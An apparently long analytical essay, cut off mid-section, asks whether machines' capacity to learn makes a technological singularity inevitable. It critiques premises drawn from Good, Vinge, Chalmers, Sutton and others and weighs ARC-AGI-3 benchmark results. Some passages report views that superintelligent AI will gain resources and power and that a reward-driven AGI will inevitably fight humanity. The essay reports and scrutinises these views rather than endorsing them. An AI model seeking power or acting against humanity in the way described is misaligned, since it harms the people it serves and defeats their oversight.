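# Does the capacity to learn make the singularity inevitable?

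## The argument and its terms

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which machines take over designing better machines, each generation hastens the next, and machine intelligence comes to far exceed human intelligence. Mathematicians, science-fiction writers, philosophers and AI researchers have discussed it since the 1950s. They still disagree about whether and when it will happen, and what the word should mean.

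Some of those who expect the singularity argue that intelligence is essentially the capacity to learn, where learning means a lasting change in a system, caused by data or experience, that improves its later performance. Since machines can learn, they conclude, machines will in time learn whatever people can learn and then more, including how to build better learners. No author has set out this whole argument in one place. The five premises below are a reconstruction from several writers, who would not all accept every one of them.

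### Good's explosion and Vinge's singularity

The idea that learning machines might overtake people is nearly as old as the electronic computer. In 1951, Alan Turing described how computers might learn and improve, and he thought they would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

The statistician I. J. Good sketched a way this could happen, and his early version relies mostly on learning. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought building that machine was the main problem, because evolution took billions of years to arrive at the human baby and spent only about a million of them on human forms. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would cost many times more than the lizard, but "the baby Newton and better"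 would cost only a small percentage more than that. People would then train the machine much as they bring up a child, through demonstration, positive and negative reinforcement, and later conversation. They would teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Good expected science to advance explosively at that stage, and he guessed the date would be 1978.

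He also allowed that he might be wrong. Machines might reach a limit and prove useful only for retrieving information, translating and similar work, though he thought such a limit unlikely. In a note he wondered whether a brain above a certain size would become impossible to organise, as some firms and countries do.

Three years later Good compressed the idea into the few sentences people remember. The philosopher David Chalmers quotes them as the basic argument for a singularity. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and people would fall far behind.

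In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) fills in the step that Good skipped. Suppose people design a machine more intelligent than themselves. It is better than they are at designing machines, so it can design one better than the best machine people could design. Since people designed it, it can therefore design a machine better than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor. If every machine does what it is capable of, the result is a series of ever more intelligent machines.

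The reasoning implies that the series rises at every step, but not by how much. A series that runs 100, 150, 175, 187.5 and so on always rises but never reaches 200. The argument also takes the first ultraintelligent machine as given. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) wrote that he believed people would most likely build it with "vast artificial neural circuitry". Today's leading AI systems are large artificial neural networks, so his view of the method, at least, was reasonable.

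Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the event its usual name. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) uses "the Singularity" for a point at which "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". In his account, the creation of greater-than-human intelligence causes it. He thought this could happen in four ways. Computers might become superhuman, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, people might become superhuman through close links with computers, or biologists might improve the human brain. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

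Vinge also made the claim of inevitability in its boldest form: "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He argued that every advance in automation brings a competitive advantage, whether economic, military or even artistic, so a country that bans the work only ensures that someone else gets there first. But he didn't assume that the singularity can happen. He described a world in which it never comes, because single neurons compute far more than most people think and the hardware of 1992 was as much as ten orders of magnitude short of the brain. People in that world end up with very powerful machines, but hardware progress levels off because nobody manages to automate the design work that further progress requires.

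### Which singularity?

Writers have used the word for quite different things, and Chalmers separates a loose, a strict and a moderate sense.

In the loose sense, a singularity is any period of ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In the strict sense, it is a moment at which speed and intelligence become infinite. The strict sense is based on a calculation. Suppose that processor speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that the designers are machines that run on the new processors. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then work twice as fast, so the second takes one year and the third six months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds four years, so in theory infinitely many doublings fit into that time. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and points out that the known laws of physics rule out the infinity.

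Greater speed is different from greater intelligence. Vinge asked his readers to imagine a dog's mind running very fast, and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to one human insight.

Chalmers takes the moderate sense of "singularity" as the core one. In this sense, a singularity is an intelligence explosion by Good's mechanism, with or without a speed explosion, and nothing has to become infinite. From here on, "singularity" means an intelligence explosion of this kind that carries machine intelligence far beyond the human level.

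The choice matters because people now say that the singularity has already begun. In July 2026, ABC News reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* that Altman had told a podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity", and explained the term as a threshold at which the technology can improve itself. Altman's own description was vaguer. According to The Indian Express, in *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, he spoke of an exponential curve on which no single moment stands out as the tipping point. That fits the loose sense well enough, but it doesn't establish the moderate one, since human effort can also produce an exponential curve. Computer hardware followed one for decades while people did most of the designing.

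### Levels of machine intelligence, and some vocabulary

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. He uses "AI" to mean a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, though "human-level AI" is a clearer name because people ordinarily call much less capable machines AI too. AI+ is a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

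In this report, "superhuman AI" means something close to AI+, a machine more capable than the most capable human across most intellectual work. A singularity requires far more than that. A machine somewhat better than the best chemist, the best lawyer and the best programmer would be superhuman but nowhere near AI++.

The scale rests on two simplifications, and Chalmers admits both. He assumes that a single measure can rank all systems by intelligence, which some people would deny. He also counts only a system's behaviour and leaves aside whether it is conscious or truly understands anything. Leaving out consciousness and understanding seems harmless here, because a machine that behaved like a superhuman engineer would change engineering whether or not it had either. The single measure is more of a worry, because real systems can be far above people at one task and well below them at another.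 This is why the definition of superhuman AI refers to "most intellectual work".

Three terms from machine learning will come up constantly.

Training is how a machine-learning system acquires its abilities. The system contains many adjustable numbers, often billions, which determine how it turns an input (a question, a photograph, a chess position) into an output. Training repeats three steps many times: the system produces an output, a procedure scores it against an example or a reward, and the numbers shift slightly in whatever direction would have improved the score.

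A model is the final set of numbers that training produces, together with the program that uses them. Most models stop changing when training ends. Researchers use the term continual learning for a system that keeps learning while people use it.

Compute is the amount of computation available to train or run a system, and researchers usually count it in arithmetic operations. Ten chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second perform about 8.6 × 10²⁰ operations in a day. Using more chips, faster chips or a longer run increases compute.

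### The five premises

With those terms in place, the argument from learning looks like this:

1. Learning is the core of intelligence.
2. Machines can learn what humans can, with feasible data and computation.
3. Machine learning can go past the human level.
4. Better learners help to build better learners, and the gains compound.
5. No physical, economic, historical or political obstacle will stop the process first.

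Premises 1, 2, 3 and 5 together yield the first conclusion, that there will be superhuman AI. The second conclusion, that there will be a singularity, requires all five premises.

Premise 1 connects learning with intelligence in general. If a large part of intelligence were something other than learning, a machine could learn very well and still be less intelligent than a person. Premise 2 includes the word "feasible" because a method that could match a human chemist only after reading a thousand times more text than humanity has written would be of no practical use. Premise 3 is needed because a machine that learns by copying people might not surpass them.

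Premise 5 covers several ways for the process to fail. The machines might need more energy or faster chips than physics permits. They might cost more than anyone would pay. Researchers might settle on other technologies for reasons that have little to do with merit. Or governments might forbid the work and successfully enforce the ban.

Premise 4 marks the difference between the two conclusions, and it's easy to overlook. Suppose it is false and the other four premises are true. Machines outdo the best people at most intellectual work, including AI research, but each improvement is so much harder to find than the last that progress goes no faster than before. That world has superhuman AI but no singularity. So when a machine beats the best human at some task, the result is evidence for premise 3 but doesn't show whether improvements compound.

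Chalmers's own argument has similar stages: there will be human-level AI, it will soon lead to AI+, and AI+ will soon lead to AI++. These correspond roughly to premises 2, 3 and 4, and none of them resembles premise 1. He qualifies each stage with "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that keeps a system from using a capacity it has, such as a disaster, unwillingness or active prevention. One of his arguments for human-level AI is that engineers could copy the workings of a brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour, which doesn't depend on any theory of what intelligence consists in. Refuting premise 1 therefore removes one reason to expect a singularity, but others may remain.

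### The nearest thing to a statement by one person

Richard Sutton comes closest to making the argument himself. He won the 2024 Turing Award and is a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to gain more reward. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, from September 2025, he said that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable" and gave four steps in support.

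| Sutton's step | Nearest premise | His support for it |
|---|---|---|
| No government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view that could arrange the outcome | 5, the political part | There is no consensus on how to run the world |
| Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works | 2 | None |
| They will not stop at the human level and will reach superintelligence | 3, and part of 5 | None |
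| Over time, the most intelligent things gain resources and power | None of the five | None |

The lack of a world authority is a fair reason to doubt that anyone could halt the research everywhere. It has no bearing on physical limits or costs, or on whether research goes in this direction at all.

The step about understanding intelligence is a prediction made without argument, and it would not establish premise 2 even if it came true. Physicists understand stars quite well, for example, but nobody can build one. Sutton's further claim that "we won't stop" at the human level conflates whether the methods can go further with whether people will choose to take them further, which the premises treat separately. The claim that the most intelligent things gain power concerns what happens after superhuman AI arrives, and neither conclusion depends on it. Sutton called all four steps "clear and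 sure to happen", and Patel said he agreed with them, so the conversation moved on without testing any.

Premise 1 is missing from the four steps, though Sutton explains elsewhere in the interview what he thinks intelligence is. Premise 4 is also missing, and he seems to have little interest in supplying it. Patel had asked him earlier what would follow once millions of artificial researchers could work on AI. Sutton replied, "Then we're done," and doubted that it made sense to use a general intelligence to obtain general intelligence again. He later said that future AIs "will design other AIs", which is the first half of Good's mechanism, but he didn't claim that the gains would compound.

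His conclusion is also broader than superhuman AI, because augmented humans would satisfy it. The undated abstract of Sutton's talk *The future of AI* has a similar line, that one can view AI as the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe". It bases future AI on learning from experience, but gives no argument that AI is inevitable.

Itamar Arel, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, had tied inevitability to learning more than a decade earlier. In *Reward-Driven Learning and the Threat of an Adversarial Artificial General Intelligence Singularity*, Arel (2011) discussed combining two techniques as a path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant roughly human-level intelligence in a machine. Reinforcement learning would choose the actions, but it scales poorly because learning becomes exponentially harder as the data gain dimensions. Deep learning,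 which uses networks with many layers, would address this by building a compact description of the situation layer by layer. Arel thought there was "some likelihood" that all the necessary pieces already existed. He also argued, using nuclear technology as his example, that danger has never kept people from embracing a new technology. This argument supports part of premise 5.

Arel's full chapter appeared in the collection *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Moor and colleagues, 2012), with a reply by William Rapaport. Rapaport quotes Arel as holding that AGI "is inevitable" and that, if people allow a reward-driven AGI to evolve, a devastating conflict between it and humanity is inescapable. Arel expects this conflict because a reward loses its effect once it arrives regularly, so the machine must seek more without limit.

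Rapaport objected that people, too, try to maximise their well-being. They sometimes endanger one another in doing so, but they have found ways to reduce the danger and could pass these on to machines. He added that a machine with truly general intelligence would have to use language and reason explicitly, so people could hope to negotiate with it. He doubted only the conflict, and said he shared Arel's "faith" that AGI is inevitable. "Faith" is an accurate word in their exchange, where neither man's case depends on defending that claim.

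### Four meanings of "inevitable"

Part of the trouble is that "inevitable" can mean at least four things:

- Logically necessary: to deny that the event will happen would be a contradiction.
- Required by physical law: given the present state of the world, the laws of nature allow no other outcome.
- Certain unless something intervenes: the event will happen if nothing blocks it.
- Very probable: the event could fail to happen, but one should bet heavily on it.

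The logical meaning of "inevitable" is unsuitable here. The singularity follows if the five premises are true, but each premise is a claim about the world that could be false. The physical meaning is hardly better. The laws of nature may permit superhuman machines, as they permit a bridge from Ireland to Iceland, but they don't require anyone to build either.

Chalmers's qualifier "absent defeaters" means that his conclusion is inevitable only in the sense of "certain unless something intervenes", and premises 1 to 4 alone would support that conclusion. Premise 5 is meant to remove the condition, as was Vinge's point about competition. But a claim about what markets, governments and armies will do over several decades can hardly be more than probable, and a conclusion that depends on it can't be any surer. The unconditional claim that a singularity will come is therefore very probable at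 best.

Several people associated with the idea claimed no more than that, or less. In a passage Vinge quotes, Good called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Muehlhauser (2012) proposed that there is a "substantial chance" of human-level AI before 2100 and, if it arrives, a "good chance" that an intelligence explosion would lead to vastly superhuman AI.

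None of the four meanings includes a date, either. What Good predicted had not happened by 1978, his date, or by the end of the century. Chalmers lists a forecast by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, later withdrawn, of a singularity by 2021. Missed dates count against the forecasters but don't refute an undated claim. Since an undated claim can never be proved wrong, Chalmers presumably set a limit for that reason. He allowed centuries for human-level AI and decades for each step after it, a cautious schedule that could still be proved wrong.

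## Is learning the core of intelligence?

The claim that learning is the core of intelligence means that a system is intelligent mainly because it can learn, and that its other abilities either come from learning or matter much less. Premise 1 has to be this strong because the undisputed claim that learning is useful isn't enough: good eyesight is also useful, but it doesn't make anyone intelligent.

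### From the child machine to the bitter lesson

Turing made the practical case for learning in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He guessed that a machine able to pass for a person in conversation would need a program of about a billion binary digits. He wrote roughly a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his rate would need some fifty years, even if they discarded nothing. He thought it would be quicker to write a program that resembled a child's mind and then educate it. He supposed that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

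Turing doubted that reward and punishment would be enough, because a pupil taught only that way can receive no more information than the rewards and punishments carry. The teacher would also need a language for giving instructions. He even considered building a complete system of logical inference into the child machine from the start. He argued that learning is the easiest way to make an intelligent machine, not that intelligence consists of learning. His comparison of a child's mind to a notebook was only a guess about how much structure a child begins with.

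Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) added evidence from seventy years of AI research. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, Sutton found that researchers had built their own knowledge of the subject into their programs, which helped for a while. Then progress levelled off, and simpler methods that used far more computation did better. In speech recognition, programs with hand-written knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical models. Sutton concluded that researchers should give programs methods for making discoveries instead of building in what people have already discovered.

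The essay names two methods, learning and search, that keep improving as computation grows, although people often cite it in favour of learning. Search means trying out many possible sequences of steps before choosing one. The essay is about which research methods work best in the long run, and it could be right about that and still leave open what intelligence is.

In the interview with Patel, Sutton said he likes the definition of intelligence by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals". Sutton pictures a life as a stream of sensations, actions and rewards, and intelligence as changing the actions to increase the rewards. He thinks knowledge consists of predictions about the stream, such as what will happen after a certain action. The outcome soon arrives, so the system can check and correct its predictions for as long as it runs.

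McCarthy's definition doesn't mention learning. A creature born with all the knowledge its goals required would be intelligent by his standard, even though it had nothing to learn. Learning matters because nobody can tell a system in advance everything it will need to know about its world.

### Two formal definitions

In *Universal Intelligence*, published in 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed to measure intelligence as success across all possible environments:

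Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, treated as a rule that selects an action given everything the agent has observed and done so far.
- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could produce and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
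- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit of complexity, so simple environments matter most.
- Υ(π) is the agent's intelligence.

No symbol in the formula stands for learning, but an agent can't score well without something like it, because the agent isn't told which environment it is in and has to find out. For example, there might be two environments, each with two levers and ten pulls. In one, only the left lever gives a reward, and in the other only the right, at 0.1 a pull. Each environment has a complexity of 3 bits and so a weight of ⅛. An agent that always pulls left earns 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, which adds ⅛ × 1 + ⅛ × 0 = 0.125 to its intelligence. An agent that starts on the left and switches if the first pull gives no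 reward earns 1 and 0.9, which adds 0.2375.

Still, the agent always follows the same rule, "start left, switch if left gives no reward", and only the history it applies the rule to changes. Legg and Hutter's measure doesn't distinguish between an agent that rewrites itself and one that only consults a record of the past.

The measure has well-known difficulties. No program can compute K(μ) for every environment, and its value depends on the programming language used. The measure also ignores how much computation the agent uses.

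François Chollet, an AI researcher, put learning at the centre. *On the Measure of Intelligence*, from 2019, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. In slightly simplified notation:

I = average over tasks T of [ ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E) ], summed over curricula C

- I is the intelligence of the system over a chosen range of tasks.
- ω is the value that the evaluator places on the task T.
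- θ is the level of skill that the system has to reach on it.
- C is a curriculum, meaning a course of training that brings the system to that level, and p(C) is its probability.
- GD is generalisation difficulty, the share of the shortest adequate solution that neither the training examples nor the system's starting state supplies.
- P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system had from the start.
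- E stands for experience, the relevant information that the system received in training, relative to the length of the solution.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, and both started with priors of 0.1. If the first needed 0.2 units of experience and the second needed 0.5, their intelligence scores are 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 2 and 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.5) = 1. The first is twice as intelligent by this measure because it needed less experience.

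The two measures differ on a system that already contains the perfect response to everything. Legg and Hutter's would give it the highest possible score, while Chollet's would give it zero, because nothing remains to generalise and so generalisation difficulty (GD) is 0. Premise 1 is nearly true by definition on Chollet's measure. On Legg and Hutter's measure, learning is the ordinary way to score well, but a system could in principle do so without it.

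### Innate structure, search and separate abilities

One rival view holds that much of intelligence is there before any learning starts. Some of it must be, because a learner can't generalise without an inductive bias, which is a tendency to expect some possibilities more than others. Suppose four boxes each hold a black or a white ball, and a learner opens three of them. Two arrangements fit what it has seen, one with a black ball in the fourth box and one with a white ball. If all sixteen possible arrangements were equally likely at the start, no method of guessing the fourth ball does better than a coin flip. The learner can do better only if some arrangements are more likely than others and it tends to expect those.

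In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) uses results of this kind to argue against defining general intelligence as the capacity to learn any task from data. He argues that a system is general only relative to a particular range of tasks. This is right, but it only slightly weakens the case that learning could produce superhuman intelligence. People can't learn every task either, and a machine that learned every task people care about better than they do would be superhuman on any reasonable view.

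How much structure a learner needs is an empirical question. Sutton's examples show that it can need less without needing none. Sutton notes that modern vision networks dropped hand-made edge detectors but kept convolution. Convolution applies the same small pattern detector at every position in an image, which builds in the assumption that a cat looks the same wherever it appears.

A defender of premise 1 might answer that evolution supplied people's innate structure and is itself a kind of learning. But natural selection changes a population over generations without any animal learning anything. If every process that fits an organism to its surroundings counts as learning, the premise holds, but we can no longer infer much from it about what a machine could achieve by training. Evolution was also slow, taking billions of years by Good's estimate to reach the human baby.

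Chess supports the case for reasoning and search. A computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by examining enormous numbers of possible continuations, and Sutton grants that learning "did not play a big role" in that program. So a machine can outdo everyone at a demanding intellectual task with very little learning of its own. Sutton also told Patel that mathematics is "more computational" and closer to planning, whereas a system has to learn the facts of the physical world. This is a significant concession, because someone who derives a new theorem from familiar axioms has gone beyond what any teacher or experiment supplied, and calling all of that learning would stretch the word.

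However, the chess machine could only play chess, and its makers had built in what people had learned about the game. Search needs a description of the possible moves and a way to judge the outcome. When nobody can supply these in advance, the system has to learn them. Learning and search seem to depend on each other, so it is hard to call either the core of intelligence.

Intelligence may have no core. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that general intelligence is the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and that it can't be ranked on a single scale without arbitrary choices. Seeing objects in a cluttered room, gripping with five fingers, understanding speech and solving verbal puzzles all take intelligence. Any formula that combines these abilities has to weight them, and different weights would be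 about as plausible. Legg and Hutter, for example, give more weight to simple environments.

Recent robot tests show how uneven language models' abilities can be. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a November 2026 evaluation in which nine language models controlled a simulated humanoid robot. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of 100 scored attempts and played a toy piano perfectly, but none of the nine put any laundry into a washing machine.

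A weaker form of Premise 1 is compatible with this view. Separate abilities might all arise through learning, but the speed of learning could then vary from one ability to another. We would have to specify which abilities a "better learner" learns better, just as we would have to specify which abilities make a system "more intelligent".

### A table, a patient and a frozen model

Three unusual cases help to separate having learned from being able to learn.

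In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described the most extreme of them, a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply. Its programmers stored every sensible conversation up to some fixed length. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It calculates nothing, and the stored conversations never change.

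Nobody could build it, because there are too many plausible texts. Claude Shannon estimated that English text carries about one bit of information per letter. At that rate, there are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or roughly 10³⁰¹, plausible texts that are 1,000 letters long, the length of little more than a minute of talk. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

As a thought experiment, the table shows that good answers don't logically require learning, now or earlier, because the entries could have come about by chance. Block thought that the machine would have no intelligence of its own, and most people agree. This judgment doesn't clearly support premise 1, because the lack of learning can't be the whole explanation. The machine doesn't reason either. Suppose that it also recorded each user's birthday and printed a greeting on the right date. It would then learn, by the definition used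 here, but it would hardly be more intelligent.

In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both of Henry Molaison's temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus on each side, to treat severe epilepsy. From then until he died in 2008, Molaison could not form most new memories, and he forgot people and events within minutes. His IQ was 112 when psychologists tested him in 1955, compared with 104 before the operation.

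Molaison's score after the surgery depended on earlier learning. He had acquired his vocabulary, his arithmetic and his grasp of how tests work before the operation, and he kept them. He evidently did not need to form lasting memories of new facts to achieve that score. But his case does not completely separate intelligence from learning, because he could still hold information in mind for as long as he attended to it, and he could pick up motor skills. When Brenda Milner had him trace a star that he could see only in a mirror, he improved over three days without remembering that he had done it before.

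An IQ test also suits someone with Molaison's injury, because it puts everything he needs in front of him and ends within hours. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that IQ scores at best correlate with broader abilities in people. Molaison could still solve problems, but he could not have followed a project from one week to the next, and he needed care for the rest of his life. Without learning, he could be intelligent at a given moment but could not use that intelligence over long periods.

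A language model is a large network trained to continue text, usually with further training on tasks that have checkable answers. Its weights, the adjustable numbers set in training, stay fixed during ordinary use. If a user explains the rules of an invented card game, the model can play by them because the program feeds the whole conversation back in each time the model produces more text. The model no longer has access to those rules when the user starts a new conversation. It resembles Molaison in this respect, although it can draw on a conversation as long as a book.

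Such a model had to learn once, since untrained weights produce gibberish. Whether it still learns depends on whether we count the stored conversation as part of the system. The weights alone don't learn, but the weights and the conversation together change with experience and perform better as a result, for as long as someone keeps the record. This learning hardly matters for familiar questions, which training already covered. It should matter a lot in unfamiliar situations, and researchers can test this.

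### ARC-AGI-3

Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes tests based on his idea of intelligence. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the third test, a set of 135 small video games that the foundation's studio invented. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most a few keys, an undo and a click. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The player has to work out what each action does and what counts as winning, then win a series of levels that require combining earlier discoveries.

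The designers tried to keep prior knowledge out. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and they are designed not to resemble existing games. The only prior knowledge they require is what psychologists call core knowledge: that objects persist and collide, that shapes have insides and outsides, that things fall and bounce, and that some things pursue goals. Most of the games are private, so developers can't train on them directly.

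To score each level, the organisers divide the number of actions a typical successful human took by the number the machine took, then square the result. If the human took 10 actions, a machine that took 20 gets 25%, and one that took 100 gets 1%. Only moves in the game count, so thinking doesn't lower the score. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last is worth a third.

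According to the ARC-AGI-3 paper, people can solve all of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the organisers kept it only if at least two of them finished every level the first time they saw it. An individual might fail at many of the games, so the human "100%" and a machine's percentage measure different things, but at launch in March 2026 the gap was too large for this to matter. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A system that completed only the first of five levels in every game, at human speed, would have scored about 6.7%. The model scores first published were slightly different, and The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gave the highest as 0.37%.

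Human help could hide a model's failure to learn. Researchers wrote a harness, a program around the model that controls what it sees and stores, using strategies suited to a few public games. The harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but in a different game the model scored 0% with or without it. The researchers had done the learning for the model, and what they learned didn't carry over to the second game.

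Scores then rose very fast, as ARC Prize's *Results* and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* record:

| Model | Date (2026) | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | None | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Not stated | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | Not stated | 97.72% |
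| GPT-6.2 | November | Not stated | 100.00% |

The two scores for GPT-6 Astra come from the same model with different kinds of memory. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter also preserves the hidden record of its earlier reasoning and compresses it when it grows too long. Neither harness contains strategies for the games. The Standard score is the fair one for comparing companies, since every model gets the same interface. The November scores probably come from the Provider Adapter, because GPT-6 is listed at 99.95% alongside them.

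Memory had already made a large difference to an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of letting the model keep its reasoning and compress long histories. The Decoder put the resulting score at 38.3%. In each comparison the weights were identical, so the gain must have come from what the system retained while it played. Some form of learning during use therefore appears necessary for unfamiliar tasks, though it can take place outside the weights.

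Astra also learned efficiently by Chollet's measure. With the Provider Adapter and its highest reasoning setting, it beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to need far more exploration than people even when they succeeded. Astra kept notes on objects, rules and plans in a compact algebraic shorthand that it made up for each game.

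One weakness of the result is that action counts measure the model's experience in the game (E in Chollet's formula) but not the knowledge it started with (P). ARC Prize believes that models could do well on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 without much adaptation because they had already seen enough similar material, whether or not anyone intended this. Between March and September, developers could have trained models on thousands of invented games in the new style. ARC Prize reports no evidence that OpenAI did this, and the private games are deliberately different from the public ones, but a high score doesn't rule out such training.

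The other weakness is that the test is narrow. Its games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite endings. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove it.

### Sutton on language models

Sutton gave his interview a year before these results, and Patel summed up his view as being that language models are a dead end. Sutton argues that a language model learns what a person would say in a situation, not what will happen next. It has no goal beyond predicting text, he says, and predicting text doesn't change the world. Without a further goal, no response is right or wrong, so the model has nothing to learn from in normal use. When something unexpected happens, it will "not make any changes". Sutton expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, just as general methods overtook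 hand-written knowledge in chess and speech.

Patel objected that models do change course in use, abandoning one approach to a mathematics problem when it fails and trying another. Sutton repeated that the models have no meaningful prediction of what will happen next, so nothing that happens can surprise them. When Patel later brought up their success at olympiad mathematics, Sutton called that a different matter, because in the physical world a system has to learn the consequences of what it does.

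In ARC-AGI-3, too, a system has to learn the consequences of its actions. A player isn't told even the goal, so it has to press keys, see what happens and revise its idea of the game when the result is unexpected. In almost every game, Astra did this with fewer actions than people need. So if Sutton meant that a system built on a language model can't adjust to surprises, he was wrong, at least about simple artificial worlds.

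Sutton may still be right about the value of reinforcement learning, his own field, which rewards models for reaching goals. Astra's developers, like their competitors, combine it with the training he criticises, in which models imitate human text. Astra's success is therefore partly due to the kind of training he recommends. Patel had proposed exactly this combination, and it has worked rather well so far, although Sutton had said that starting from human knowledge "has always turned out to be bad" in practice.

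ARC-AGI-3 also doesn't test continual learning, meaning whether what a system learns in use builds up over its lifetime. It measures each game separately, so it can't show whether a player that has finished fifty games is better prepared for the next one than it was for the first. A person who spends five years in a job gets better at it in ways that go well beyond any notes. Whether written notes and compressed histories can replace this kind of learning over years is an open question.

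In the robot evaluation that Laurente-Ticong describes, each model had five practice runs per task and could save instructions for itself, yet all stayed poor at grasping. Perhaps a grip is hard to put into words. The robot's controls may also have been the problem, because in a separate experiment with real robot arms, better control software raised Astra's successes from 5 to 10 out of 10.

*Experience beats knowledge* (NUS News, 2025) reports on a lecture in Singapore where Sutton said that most existing reinforcement-learning methods can't learn continually either. He expected superintelligent agents to take several decades. Since researchers still have to achieve continual learning with his preferred approach, its absence doesn't show that language models in particular are a dead end.

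### Necessary, but sufficient?

Molaison's case and the ARC-AGI-3 scores both support the claim that learning is necessary for intelligence, at least for any system that someone could build and that has to cope with new situations. If this is true, a machine that never learned anything would not be intelligent, but it doesn't follow that a machine that learns is intelligent.

A spam filter learns to catch more junk from the messages that users mark, but few people would call it intelligent. Squirrels are much more impressive learners, and they learn continually from experience, in pursuit of goals. Just after Patel pointed out that no animal can go to the moon or make semiconductors, Sutton told him that if researchers understood a squirrel, they would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence. But if learning were sufficient, it would be hard to explain why squirrels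 can't do these things. Something else must make the difference, perhaps language, a better inductive bias, a larger brain or the habit of copying what earlier generations worked out.

A defender can say that premise 1 was only about learning powerful enough to acquire anything a human can. Such learning may well be sufficient for intelligence. But then the existence of machines that learn no longer shows that any machine has this capacity. The argument needs separate evidence that machines can learn what people learn, using an amount of data and computation that someone could provide.

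## Can a machine learn everything a human can?

Most people who doubt premise 2, that machines can feasibly learn what humans can, doubt a particular method, as Sutton doubts language models. Two groups of critics go further. One claims to have proved that no method of learning from data can produce a human-like machine in any reasonable time. The other claims that no computer program can equal human intelligence, whether or not it learns. If either is right, premise 2 is false and the argument from learning fails.

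### An engineer with perfect data

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue that human-level AI is not inevitable. They accept that thinking is a kind of computation, so a program that thinks like a human exists in principle. But they argue that nobody could find it by machine learning, because the search is NP-hard.

Suppose one method takes n² steps to solve a problem of size n, and another takes 2ⁿ. At n = 100, the first takes 10,000 steps and the second takes about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would finish the first in far less than a second, but would need about 40,000 years for the second. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

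NP is a class of problems, such as Sudoku, whose solutions are quick to check but may be slow to find. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast method for one NP-hard problem would give a fast method for everything in NP. Nobody has found one in more than fifty years, and most computer scientists believe none exists, but nobody has proved this.

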